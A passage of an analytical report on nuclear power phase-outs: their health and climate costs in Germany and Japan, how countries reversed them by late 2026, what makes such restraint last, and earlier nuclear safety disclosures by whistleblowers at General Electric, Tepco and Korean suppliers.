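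The effect on the climate is less certain than the effect on health. German power stations need permits for their carbon dioxide under a Europe-wide cap, so extra emissions in Germany can lead to cuts elsewhere. Those cuts do not reduce the particles that people living near a German coal plant breathe.

These estimates also cover all the harm from closing the reactors. Only part of that harm was due to Fukushima, because Germany's 2002 law might have closed most of the oldest plants about two years later anyway.

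### Cold homes in Japan

Japan's shutdown affected health through electricity bills. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fuel, and fossil fuels' share of generation rose from 62 to 88 per cent in four years. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) investigated whether people died because they heated their homes less.

The researchers compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. Before the accident, regions got between zero and 44 per cent of their electricity from reactors. By the end of 2014, household prices had risen by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region but by only 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no reactors. The researchers followed 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. A 10 per cent price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3 per cent, after a two-month delay because people learned the price from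 their bills. Households responded more strongly in winter than in summer.

Freezing weather raised the death rate more when electricity was expensive. The extra deaths came from cardiovascular disease, consistent with cold thickening the blood and narrowing blood vessels. Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. Those cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, so they estimate more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

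The conclusion that higher prices killed more people than the accident depends on extending the study's result from 21 cities to the whole country, because the toll in those cities is about the same as the accident's. Even the estimate for the cities may be too high. In the study, prices rose by 14 per cent in Okinawa, where closing reactors cannot have been the cause, and expensive oil probably raised prices elsewhere too. If prices everywhere would have risen by 14 per cent without the shutdown, the shutdown caused only half to two-thirds of the increase in Tokyo, Kansai and Hokkaido, and perhaps 700 or 800 of the deaths.

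Sapporo, in the far north, has only about 5 per cent of the cities' population but some 60 per cent of their exposure to freezing weather, because it had 2,011 freezing hours a year against an average of 173 across the cities. Many homes in the north burn kerosene or gas, so electricity prices should matter less there. The link between prices and deaths remained when the researchers left out the northern cities, but the estimated number of deaths would be much smaller if the link were weak in Sapporo.

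On the other hand, the study counts only deaths from cold and leaves out those caused by pollution from the extra coal, oil and gas. It also mentions research by He and Tanaka, who found that Japan's campaigns to save energy after the shutdown increased deaths in hot weather.

### The 318 million life-years

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in building reactors after Chernobyl caused a much larger loss, 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

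They began with satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020. When a nuclear plant opened, haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth, leaving out Chinese plants, where the drop was larger. They converted haze into fine particles with a formula from NASA, and particles into life expectancy with an index from the University of Chicago. Multiplying by the local population gave 816,058 life-years saved per plant. For the number of missing plants, they took their estimate that each country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl and multiplied it by 34 countries and 38 years:

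0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389

389 × 816,058 ≈ 317 million

Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the result literally. Their pollution data begin 15 years after the accident, and a new reactor in the 1980s may have displaced more or less fossil fuel than one in the 2000s. They also assume that the plants that were never built would have had at least as many people living nearby as existing plants do.

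The total also combines a count of 389 reactors with a figure for life-years per plant, although a typical plant has two or more reactors. Correcting this would cut the total by at least half. The Chicago index measures what people gain from breathing cleaner air all their lives, but many of the missing reactors would have opened only recently. The American share is 173, although utilities there had stopped ordering reactors well before Chernobyl.

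Coal's death rates imply far fewer lost life-years than the published figure. If the 389 reactors had opened at a steady pace over the 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years and generated around 52,000 terawatt-hours. Producing that much electricity from hard coal would kill about 1.3 million people. At ten years of life lost per death, that is 13 million life-years, about one twenty-fifth of the published figure.

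If Chernobyl was responsible for only a quarter of the shortfall in reactors, the slowdown it caused would still have led to over 300,000 deaths, about eight times the highest projected death toll from the accident itself. Gas would have caused far fewer deaths than coal, but coal was the main alternative in many countries during the 1980s and 1990s.

More reactors would also have meant more accidents. Worldwide, there have been two very large radioactive releases in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 10,000. At that rate, 7,400 extra reactor-years would be expected to produce about 0.7 more. Even if such an accident killed 40,000 people, the expected toll would be about 30,000, a small fraction of the 1.3 million deaths from coal.

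### Older reactors

Deciding not to build reactors did not make the existing ones safer. Utilities with no replacements ready kept old plants running, often past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by 3.75 years relative to reactors elsewhere.

They then estimated how this affected safety, using a database of incidents and accidents from 1950 to 2014. Older reactors and earlier designs had more incidents. Based on age and design alone, the predicted risk in democracies rose by 0.053 relative to other countries, about a quarter of the overall average of 0.196.

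That prediction covers events much smaller than a meltdown, and it assigns the same risk to every reactor of a given age and generation. It cannot account for better training or new equipment, so it is weak evidence that old reactors became more dangerous in practice. The case that countries missed out on better designs is stronger. Engineers calculate that newer reactors would suffer core damage 3 to 60 times per 100 million reactor-years, compared with 1,000 times for older ones. Such calculations have been too optimistic before, but newer designs have a real advantage because many can use gravity and natural circulation to cool the core if the power fails.

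Germany's phase-out had the opposite effect on the age of its reactors, because it closed the oldest first.

### What the American industry changed

Reactors that kept running after Three Mile Island became much more reliable. In December 1979, on a recommendation from the Kemeny Commission, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company that runs a power reactor in the United States belongs to it. The companies, which the political scientist Joseph Rees described as "hostages of each other", had a strong motive to cooperate, since a second accident at any plant could have led the government to close them all.

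About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other utilities, who watch the staff at work and know from experience where people cut corners. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the results with chief executives in private meetings with their peers. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium. INPO accredits training programmes and circulates reports of equipment failures, so that other plants can fix a fault before it causes an accident. At Three Mile Island, the operators did not know that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier.

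INPO cannot close a plant, but it can pressure the plant's owners. In 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, and then took its complaints to the company's board. The chief executive and the president both left in 1988.

In 1980 American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of what they could have generated at full power all year. Since the early 2000s they have produced about 90 per cent. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to fewer than one. Between 1990 and 2010 the number of American reactors dropped from 112 to 104, but their annual output rose by about 230 terawatt-hours, as much as about 30 new reactors would have supplied. Better operation made up for part of the electricity the country lost by not building new reactors.

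INPO deserves only some of the credit, because the NRC's new rules took effect over the same years. Makarin and colleagues also cite research showing that competition in electricity markets made plants more efficient from the late 1990s, with no detectable loss of safety. Inspections also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid, unnoticed by INPO or the NRC, had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

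In 1989, after Chernobyl, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. GZERO Media (2026) writes that all countries installed faster shutdown systems, but this applies mainly to Chernobyl-type reactors, which engineers modified to correct their worst flaws. Fukushima's owner belonged to the association, but the association's reviews did not lead the company to protect its generators from a large tsunami.

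### Accidents avoided, waste and renewables

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers could justify the German closures only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. If very large releases happen once per 10,000 reactor-years, ten German reactors would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a release each year. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at ¥21.5 trillion, then about €180 billion. If a German accident cost the same, the expected cost would be about €180 million a year, one-seventeenth of the lowest estimate of the closures' cost. Toulouse School of Economics likewise puts the benefits of closure at under $200 million a year.

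Two accidents are too few to give a reliable probability. An accident in Germany might also cost several times as much as Fukushima, because Germany is densely populated and the wind at Fukushima carried most of the fallout out to sea. But even at four times the cost, the expected loss would be only €720 million a year. People may reasonably pay extra to avoid a catastrophe that forces a whole region to evacuate, though here they would have to be willing to pay several times the expected loss.

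Nuclear waste is a weaker reason to close working reactors early. Closing them prevents new waste, but Germany still has to find a permanent site for the waste its reactors produced over half a century.

The best argument for the phase-out is that it helped renewable energy. *Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power is fundamentally sensible* (Gawel and Strunz, 2014) argues that replacing both nuclear power and fossil fuels with renewables makes economic sense in the long run. The coalition that negotiated the first phase-out also passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed generous prices for wind and solar power. German demand then helped manufacturers make solar panels cheap enough for the rest of the world. The figure of €3 billion to €8 billion a year does not include this benefit.

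*Comparing electricity transitions* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2017) found that Germany and Japan followed very similar energy paths until the 1990s. Germany then became a leader in renewables while phasing out reactors, and Japan did the reverse. This fits the idea that the two technologies compete for political support, although a comparison of two countries cannot prove it.

However, the 2000 law came before Germany had closed any large reactor under the phase-out. The growth of renewables may have depended on a promise to end nuclear power, but not on the sudden shutdown of 2011. Deschenes reports that coal and imports replaced most of the lost power, even after accounting for the extra investment in renewables that followed.

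Closing reactors later would have given renewables more time to grow. *Nuclear phase-out*, a study of carbon dioxide emissions, describes simulations by Knopf and others in which a German nuclear exit in 2015, rather than 2020 or 2022, added 64 million tonnes of emissions. Running the reactors until 2038 would have avoided 45 to 70 million tonnes. Germany could have built the same wind and solar plants and closed its coal plants first, but coal had strong defenders in the mining regions and in the Social Democratic Party (SPD).

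## Which decisions lasted and which were reversed

By December 2026, most of the countries that had decided to give up nuclear power had reversed that decision or were close to doing so, but few were getting more electricity from reactors as a result. A parliament can lift a ban with one vote, but a reactor also needs a licence, trained staff and an owner willing to pay for it. The table lists policy and operation separately.

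| Country | Law or policy | Reactors in service | Closed reactors that have run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | New reactors allowed since 2011 | 6 | 0 |
| Belgium | Phase-out law repealed in 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| Switzerland | Parliament has lifted the ban on new reactors, public vote expected | 4 | 0 |
| Italy | Government moving to allow new reactors | 0 | 0 |
| Taiwan | Voters have rejected the phase-out | 0 | 0 |
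| Spain | Phase-out in force, but the election winners want to cancel it | 7 | 0 |
| Japan | Government supports restarts | 15 | 15 |
| Germany | Phase-out complete | 0 | 0 |
| United States | Government wants to quadruple capacity by 2050 | 94 | 0 (3 planned) |

### Sweden and Belgium

Sweden's parliament had set a 2010 deadline for closing the country's twelve reactors. It dropped the deadline in 1997, when the reactors supplied about half of the country's electricity and no replacement was in sight. The two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, still closed in 1999 and 2005. In 2009 the Centre Party, which had led the opposition to reactors in the 1970s, accepted new ones in a deal with its coalition partners. The following year parliament voted 174 to 172 to let owners replace old reactors.

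No owner did, and between 2016 and 2020 owners permanently closed four more reactors because electricity was cheap and Sweden had taxed nuclear capacity heavily. Sweden lost twice as many reactors after the phase-out ended as it had closed under the policy. A right-wing government that took office in 2022 removed the remaining limits on the number and location of reactors and offered state loans for new ones. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) names Sweden, France and Finland as leaders of nuclear power in the European Union, but Sweden still had only six reactors and had not begun building a seventh.

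Belgium passed a law in 2003 that limited each of its seven reactors to 40 years of operation, so the last would have closed in 2025. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a coalition that included the Greens decided to keep the two newest running until 2035. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025. Isachenkov's statement that Belgium also extended its reactors' lives is true only of those two. Three others closed in 2025, two of them after the repeal, because their owner, Engie, had spent years preparing to shut them and did not want to keep running them.

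### Switzerland, Italy and Austria

In 2017, 58 per cent of Swiss voters approved a law that banned new reactors, and the ban took effect in 2018. Switzerland never set closing dates for its existing reactors. In August 2024, the government proposed lifting the ban, arguing that it was "not compatible" with the goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 (Fortune, 2024). The energy minister, Albert Rösti, said he did not expect a new plant within ten years but wanted to keep the option open.

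In June 2026 the Swiss lower house voted 100 to 97 to send the plan to lift the nuclear ban back to the government, because members wanted to know who would pay. They argued, World Radio Switzerland reported, that no nuclear plant anywhere had ever been built without state support. The house then approved the plan by 108 to 87. The Greens have announced a referendum, probably in early 2027, in which voters could keep the ban they had imposed.

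Nobody has concrete plans to build a new nuclear power station in Switzerland, according to Fakti.bg, which cites the German news agency DPA. *Switzerland heading towards referendum on construction of new nuclear plants* (Blackburn, 2026) therefore overstates the measure by describing it as a plan to build them.

In Italy, Giorgia Meloni's government approved a bill in 2025 to allow new reactors, mainly small ones. The country closed its last plants by 1990, so it has none to restart and would need a new regulator, new sites and new staff. Austria has kept its 1978 ban, which parliament wrote into constitutional law in 1999 and which no large party wants to lift.

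### Taiwan's referendums

Taiwan closed all its reactors on schedule and almost immediately began to reconsider. The Kuomintang (KMT) built the plants during decades of authoritarian rule. Jessica Lovering writes in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that this was part of the reason the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which came out of the democracy movement, opposed them.

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party won power in 2016 and passed a law to phase out nuclear power by 2025. Voters abolished the deadline in a referendum in November 2018, but the government still refused to extend any plant's licence or restart any reactor. It let the licences expire after 40 years. The first expired in December 2018 and the last in May 2025, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Decommissioning Regulations*.

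In December 2021, Taiwan's voters rejected a proposal to open Lungmen, an unfinished fourth nuclear plant. Later, days before the last reactor closed, the KMT and a smaller ally used their majority in the legislature to allow reactors to run for 60 years. In an August 2025 referendum on restarting the Maanshan plant, nearly three-quarters of those who voted said yes, but the proposal failed because they made up less than the required quarter of the electorate.

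In March 2026, President Lai Ching-te, a DPP politician, announced that Taipower, the state utility, would apply to restart Maanshan and a second plant, Kuosheng. Taipei Times (2026) described this as a reversal of the government's policy. In September the regulator finished its technical review of Maanshan, but the DPP's leader in the legislature said it was too early to conclude that the government had decided on a restart, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT demands Lai apologize as nuclear power restart nears approval* (2026).

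In the referendum of 28 November 2026, about 62 per cent voted to abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. The 7.4 million votes in favour came to 37 per cent of the electorate (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026). Turnout was much higher than in 2025 because Taiwan held local elections on the same day. In *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy and reopen door to nuclear* (Wu, 2026), the political scientist Wei-hao Huang said that he had barely seen the subject come up in the campaign and that the KMT had wanted it on the ballot to bring out its supporters. The result is therefore weaker evidence that voters changed their minds than the margin suggests.

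The vote does not restart any reactor. The cabinet insists on assured safety, social consensus and a solution for the waste. Taipower expects inspections to take 18 to 24 months after the regulator approves the restart plan, according to World Nuclear News' *Taipower applies to restart Maanshan plant*. The oldest plant, Jinshan, will probably never restart. Taipei Times (2025) reported that a Taipower study had ruled out restarting it because the reactors had been off for more than eight years and the equipment had aged severely.

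### Spain after the election

In 2019 Spain's government and the plants' owners agreed to close the country's seven reactors by 2035, starting with Almaraz 1 in October 2027. In August 2026 Pedro Sánchez's Socialist government let both Almaraz reactors run until June 2030. It cited the effect of the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East on energy prices, according to World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant*. The government called the extension "limited and temporary" and kept 2035 as the closing date for the last reactor.

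The Socialists lost the election of 29 November. Provisional results gave the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox 184 seats between them, eight more than a majority. According to Jordi Company's *PP y Vox suman 184 escaños en el escrutinio provisional* (2026), both parties want to repeal the closure timetable, and the People's Party has promised to process extensions for all five plants within its first hundred days, subject to the safety regulator's approval. Voters had other concerns, such as housing costs and inflation, and Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) says that energy did not decide the election.

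No Spanish reactor has closed under the 2019 agreement, so to reverse it a new government would mostly have to change the closure dates. An older decision has proved much more durable. In 1984 another Socialist government halted work on five unfinished reactors, and nobody has started building a reactor in Spain since.

### Japan's slow restart

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. In September 2012 a centre-left government set a goal of giving up nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. It lost an election three months later, and the Liberal Democratic Party, which supports reactors, has led every government since.

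Even so, most reactors stayed off for years. A new regulator introduced standards in July 2013 that required better protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and owners also waited for the consent of prefectural governors. Courts sometimes intervened after a restart. In March 2016, judges in Otsu ordered a reactor at the Takahama plant to shut down a few weeks after it had restarted, and a higher court overturned the order a year later.

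Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan's largest plant, took longer still. It belongs to Tepco, which also owns Fukushima Daiichi. The regulator approved the safety of two of the plant's reactors in December 2017 but barred Tepco from running the plant between 2021 and 2023 because of security lapses. The governor of Niigata consented in November 2025. One of the two reactors restarted in January 2026, more than eight years after the regulator approved it.

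Japan's government pushed harder for restarts after fuel prices rose in 2022. A law passed in 2023 excludes time lost to shutdowns from the 60-year limit on a reactor's life. By April 2026, Isachenkov reports, Japan had restarted 15 reactors and ten more were going through approval. Of the original 54, owners have permanently closed 21, and nobody is trying to restart about eight others. Fifteen years after the Fukushima accident, fewer than half of the 33 surviving reactors had run again, even though a government that supported restarts had been in office for most of that time.

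### Germany's closed plants

In June 2026 a group of former German plant managers wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz that restarting reactors was "technically feasible and sensible". World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that they asked the government to stop the dismantling, change the nuclear law and give investors incentives. They relied on a study by the Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a German pro-nuclear association. The study concluded that up to 14 reactors could be modernised, assuming that dismantling stopped and preparations began in January 2027.

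The study predicts that restarted reactors would attract investors without government support once politicians removed the obstacles, but the managers ask for incentives in their letter. They blame nuclear law for keeping outside investors away, and they admit that the plants' present operators have no interest in running them under current rules. A restart without those operators would be difficult, since they own the sites and employ the people who know the plants.

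Merz has said he regrets the exit but considers it irreversible, because the operators told him they were "too far along with demolition". The owner of the Gundremmingen plant in Bavaria blew up both cooling towers in October 2025. Merz also governs with the Social Democrats, who have opposed nuclear power since 1986, so he might not have been able to restart the reactors even if they had been intact. Some members of his party now talk about small reactors of a future design instead.

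### American rules and American restarts

The United States had no phase-out to reverse, but President Donald Trump's administration is trying to change the rules that helped make reactors slow and expensive to build. On 23 May 2025, Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One told the safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026.

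The order also directed the NRC to reconsider two principles of radiation protection: that even a small dose carries some risk, and that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. Guerra and Khlaaf, safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object that neither principle has a well-tested replacement.

A few weeks after the orders, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chair of the NRC. Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat in Congress, has complained that the agency must now send its rules to the White House for approval. He also said that two commissioners had warned they could be fired for refusing, on safety grounds, to approve a reactor. Lovering, who quotes Pallone, supports nuclear power. She fears that the public will associate reactors with one divisive president, though she is not worried about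 the safety of the plants. Her example is the Bataan plant in the Philippines, which the dictator Ferdinand Marcos built. His successors mothballed it in 1986, shortly after his fall and the Chernobyl accident, and it has never run.

Lovering acknowledges that American support for reactors is broader than that comparison suggests. Wisconsin repealed its restrictions on new plants in 2016 and Montana in 2021. Illinois, under a Democratic governor, lifted its ban on small reactors and then on large ones. California decided in 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon open for at least five more years, though its ban on new plants remained. In June 2025 New York's governor, also a Democrat, told the state power authority to build at least one gigawatt of nuclear capacity.

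Owners are trying to revive three closed plants: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. The Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for the work, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). Together the plants would supply 2.25 gigawatts, so the loans come to about $2 per watt, though they may not cover the full cost of the restarts. The new Vogtle reactors cost more than $15 per watt.

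All three plants closed mainly because their electricity was too expensive. In Iowa, for example, the utility expected cheaper sources, including wind, to save customers $300 million. The plants are being revived because the price of electricity changed, and two of them now have contracts with technology companies that will pay extra for carbon-free power for their data centres. Their revival does not reverse an act of restraint, because fear of an accident did not close them. Indian Point, north of New York City, is a better test of whether restraint lasts, because it closed in 2021 after the state's governor had campaigned against it on safety grounds. It is not among the three plants being revived.

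The restarts are also unproven. As of October 2026, no commercial reactor was known to have generated electricity again after its owner had begun decommissioning it. Palisades has a chance of doing so because its new owner had started dismantling it but had done nothing irreversible.

### Why governments changed course

Expensive gas was the most immediate reason for reversals after 2022. Belgium decided to extend the lives of its two newest reactors within weeks of the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and Japan's government began to press for faster restarts that summer. Taiwan had made itself more vulnerable to high gas prices by replacing reactors with imported gas. Lovering reports that Taiwan's power stations burned 34 per cent more gas in 2025 than in 2019.

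The Middle East war of 2026 added to the pressure, mainly by giving hesitant governments, such as Spain's, a reason to act. Fatih Birol, who heads the International Energy Agency, told the Associated Press that he was now "100% sure nuclear is coming back". But most of the reversals began before the war. The Swiss government proposed lifting its ban in 2024, Taiwan's legislature and Belgium's parliament changed their laws in 2025, and the owners of Almaraz requested their extension in October 2025.

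Climate policy gave governments another argument for nuclear power, because a party that wants to cut emissions finds it harder to defend closing a plant that emits almost none. The European Commission now treats nuclear power as clean energy alongside wind and solar, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called Europe's retreat from it a "strategic mistake". Lai mentioned the European Union's charge on carbon-intensive imports when he announced Taiwan's restart plan, according to WISE International (2026).

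Demand from data centres matters most where a plant already exists. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies hope for 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028, although a new project often takes 10 to 20 years. A restart or an extension might be ready in time, but a new plant would not. In Taiwan, Lai cited rising demand from AI but also said the island could keep its electricity supply stable without reactors until 2032, so his decision was a precaution rather than a response to a shortage.

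Public support for nuclear power had recovered in several countries by then, which made reversal safer for politicians, but voters seldom demanded it. In Sweden, Belgium and Spain, the policy changed because parties made coalition deals or won elections fought mainly on other issues.

### Seven conditions for lasting restraint

The history of these decisions suggests seven conditions that might make restraint last:

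1. A visible event with a clear cause. A country meets this condition if it made its decision within two years of one of the three accidents.
2. Organised opposition with a party ally. The ally must have been strong enough to block a reversal at the latest national decision.
3. Veto points that let opponents stop a reactor the national government wants.
4. A product that is already slow to build, costly and tied to a site.
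5. Substitutes that can replace most of the lost electricity from domestic sources.
6. Little advantage handed to rivals.
7. Steps that are hard to undo, such as dismantling.

The table applies these conditions to ten countries. Several entries are judgement calls, and patterns are easier to find when the outcomes are already known.

| Country | Event | Party ally | Veto points | Slow, costly, fixed | Substitutes | Little gain for rivals | Hard to undo | Restraint by December 2026 |
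|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Austria | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Italy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Holds so far |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly reversed |
| Sweden | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Reversed in law |
| Belgium | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly reversed |
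| Taiwan | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Reversed in policy |
| United States | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Being reversed |
| Switzerland | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Reversal awaits a vote |
| Spain | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reversal likely |

The clearest difference between the cases is whether a country took steps that are hard to undo. Restraint has held in all three countries whose reactors cannot easily be brought back into service, and has weakened in the other seven. Germany's history supports this. Parliament could extend the lives of 17 working reactors in 2010 by changing a law, but by the time a chancellor expressed regret about the exit in 2026, the plants had closed.

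Part of this result is true by definition, because a dismantled reactor cannot run. Dismantling also protects a decision only once the decision has already survived for several years, because it takes a country that long to reach that stage. The interval between the decision and the closures therefore matters a great deal. Italy closed its plants within three years of its referendum, and Germany shut eight reactors at once in 2011. Sweden set a deadline 30 years away and closed its first reactor only after 19, while Spain planned its first closure for eight years after its agreement. Both timetables gave opponents several elections to undo the policy. Taiwan closed its reactors on time but had not dismantled the newer ones when its politics changed.

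Support from a political party is the next best predictor of whether restraint lasts. Restraint has held in both countries where such a party could block a reversal. In Sweden the Centre Party changed its position, and in Belgium and Spain the parties behind the phase-out lost power. Italy is the exception, since its restraint has outlasted several governments that wanted reactors.

Veto points existed in all three countries where restraint has held, but also in four where it has weakened. They make existing arrangements harder to change. American opponents used them to keep finished reactors from opening, and Japanese governors used them to keep idle reactors off for a decade. Veto points have mostly slowed reversals rather than stopped them when no party in power shared the opponents' aims. Referendums can also favour either side, as the Taiwanese votes show.

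Whether a country acted after a visible accident does little to explain whether its decision lasted. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland all acted soon after one and have since changed course, while Austria's ban, which has lasted, came before all three accidents. An accident can hasten a decision, as it did in Germany, but its influence fades unless something else keeps the decision in force.

The availability of substitutes is also a poor predictor of which decisions last. Italy relies heavily on imported energy and still has no reactors, while Spain has plenty of sun and wind and is likely to keep its plants. The price of substitutes does help explain when countries reconsider, as in 2022.

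Two of the conditions hardly vary across these ten countries, so comparing the countries cannot test them properly. New reactors everywhere are slow and costly to build and tied to a site. This does help explain why, within countries, governments have found it much easier to keep or restart old reactors than to build new ones. Sweden has allowed new reactors for more than 15 years but has not started building one, and Italy may go on without reactors for the same reason even if it lifts its ban. Dismantling old plants would matter far less if companies could replace them quickly and cheaply.

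These countries also didn't give rivals much of an advantage by giving up reactors. If they had, restraint might have been much shorter. In Taiwan, the KMT now argues that the island's chip and AI industries need nuclear power to stay competitive, and American officials make a similar argument about AI and manufacturing. Both countries are trying to bring reactors back, but gas prices and party politics were pushing Taiwan in that direction anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the argument about competition mattered.

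## What followed warnings that came without a disaster

Most of the AI warnings of 2026 were disclosures, in which a company, an investigator or a departing employee released evidence that a technology was dangerous before it had done serious harm. None of the warnings followed a disaster comparable to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima, which destroyed reactors and drove people from their homes. The nuclear industry's own disclosures are therefore a fairer comparison than its accidents. The main cases are from California in 1976, Japan in 2002 and South Korea in 2012 and 2013.

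### Three engineers leave General Electric

On 2 February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. The three managers had more than 50 years at the company between them, and they said they would campaign against nuclear power.

Their most specific evidence concerned the Mark I, a containment design that General Electric had sold to many utilities. In an accident, steam from the reactor would rush through pipes into a ring-shaped pool of water, which would condense it and keep the pressure down. While testing a newer design, the company had learned that the steam could throw the water upwards and strain the structure in ways its designers had not planned for. Bridenbaugh had led the review of this problem and thought the plants should shut until engineers solved it.

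The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that its staff already knew about the problems the three men listed, and it let the plants run. One of its project managers, Robert Pollard, resigned over safety the same month. The fault in the Mark I containments was real, and utilities spent years strengthening them under an NRC programme, but no plant closed permanently because of the resignations. Five of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi also had Mark I containments. Those that failed in 2011 did so after a long loss of cooling, a different problem from the one Bridenbaugh had reviewed.

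The engineers resigned four months before Californians voted on Proposition 15, and campaigned for it. The measure would have banned new reactors and forced existing ones to cut their output in steps unless two conditions were met. Accident victims had to be able to claim full compensation, which federal law limited, and two-thirds of the state legislature had to agree that safety systems and waste storage worked. On 8 June about two-thirds of voters rejected it. Voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November.

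Five days before the California vote, Governor Jerry Brown signed three milder bills, which legislators had put forward partly as an alternative to Proposition 15. One ordered a study of building reactors underground. The other two banned new reactors until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved ways to reprocess used fuel and to dispose of nuclear waste permanently. Reactors already under construction at San Onofre and Diablo Canyon were exempt and opened in the 1980s. But in 1978, San Diego's utility abandoned Sundesert, a two-reactor plant it had planned near the Arizona border, after the state refused to exempt it.

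California's ban has lasted 50 years because the United States still has no permanent disposal site for nuclear waste. The engineers' resignations contributed only a little to the ban. Campaigners had collected the signatures for Proposition 15 in 1975, before anyone resigned, and the ban depends on waste disposal rather than on reactor containments. The resignations did give the campaign publicity while legislators were looking for a compromise.

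### Tepco's inspection records

Kei Sugaoka, an inspector for General Electric, found cracks in a steam dryer at Fukushima Daiichi in 1989. He later said that Tepco, the plant's owner, had made his team edit the evidence out of an inspection video. In 2000, after losing his job, he wrote to the Japanese ministry responsible for nuclear power. The ministry's safety agency took two years to make the matter public and in the meantime gave Tepco his name.

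On 29 August 2002 the agency announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection and repair records, affecting 13 of Tepco's 17 reactors. Many of them concealed cracks in the steel shroud around the reactor core. Tepco's president, chairman and three other senior figures resigned. Investigators then found that in 1991 and 1992 staff had pumped air into the containment of Fukushima Daiichi 1 to make it pass a leak test. The agency ordered that reactor to stay shut down for a year.

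Tepco shut its other reactors in turn for inspection, and by 15 April 2003 all 17 were off. They normally supplied around 40 per cent of the company's electricity. Tepco brought old oil and gas plants back into service and asked customers to use less power. The summer was cool, and Tokyo had no blackouts. The first reactor restarted in early May, after local officials agreed, and the last in 2005.

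Most of the cracks turned out not to be dangerous. Japanese rules had required plants to stay as good as new, which gave operators a reason to hide harmless wear. In 2003 the government began to let owners run a reactor with a small crack if they could show it was safe. The change was sensible, but it addressed the problem Sugaoka had reported, not Tepco's habits in general. In 2007 the company admitted to more falsification, including hiding an accidental chain reaction at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978. By 2011 it still had not protected the plant against a large tsunami.

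The scandal had one longer effect. The governor of Fukushima Prefecture withdrew his consent for Tepco to use fuel containing plutonium, and the company did not load any there until 2010.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

In November 2012 South Korea's government announced that eight suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates over ten years. The certificates covered more than 7,600 parts, such as fuses and switches, worth less than $1 million in total. Most of the parts in use were in two reactors at Yeonggwang, on the south-west coast. Both reactors shut down while workers replaced the parts, and restarted about two months later.

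The next spring, a tip-off led to the more serious discovery that a testing company had altered test results for control cables, which carry signals to safety equipment during an accident. Some of the cables had failed their tests. On 28 May 2013 the safety commission ordered two reactors to shut down and kept a third, which was off for maintenance, from restarting. A fourth was finished but could not open. Others were off for unrelated reasons. In early June, ten of the country's 23 reactors were not running, and the government restricted air conditioning in public buildings.

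The three reactors restarted in January 2014 with new cables. By then prosecutors had charged about 100 people, including a former head of the state nuclear company. That month the government lowered its goal for nuclear power from 41 per cent of generating capacity by 2030 to 29 per cent by 2035. The scandal and Fukushima both contributed to the change. Even the lower goal required more than a dozen new reactors.

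| Disclosure | Who imposed the halt | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
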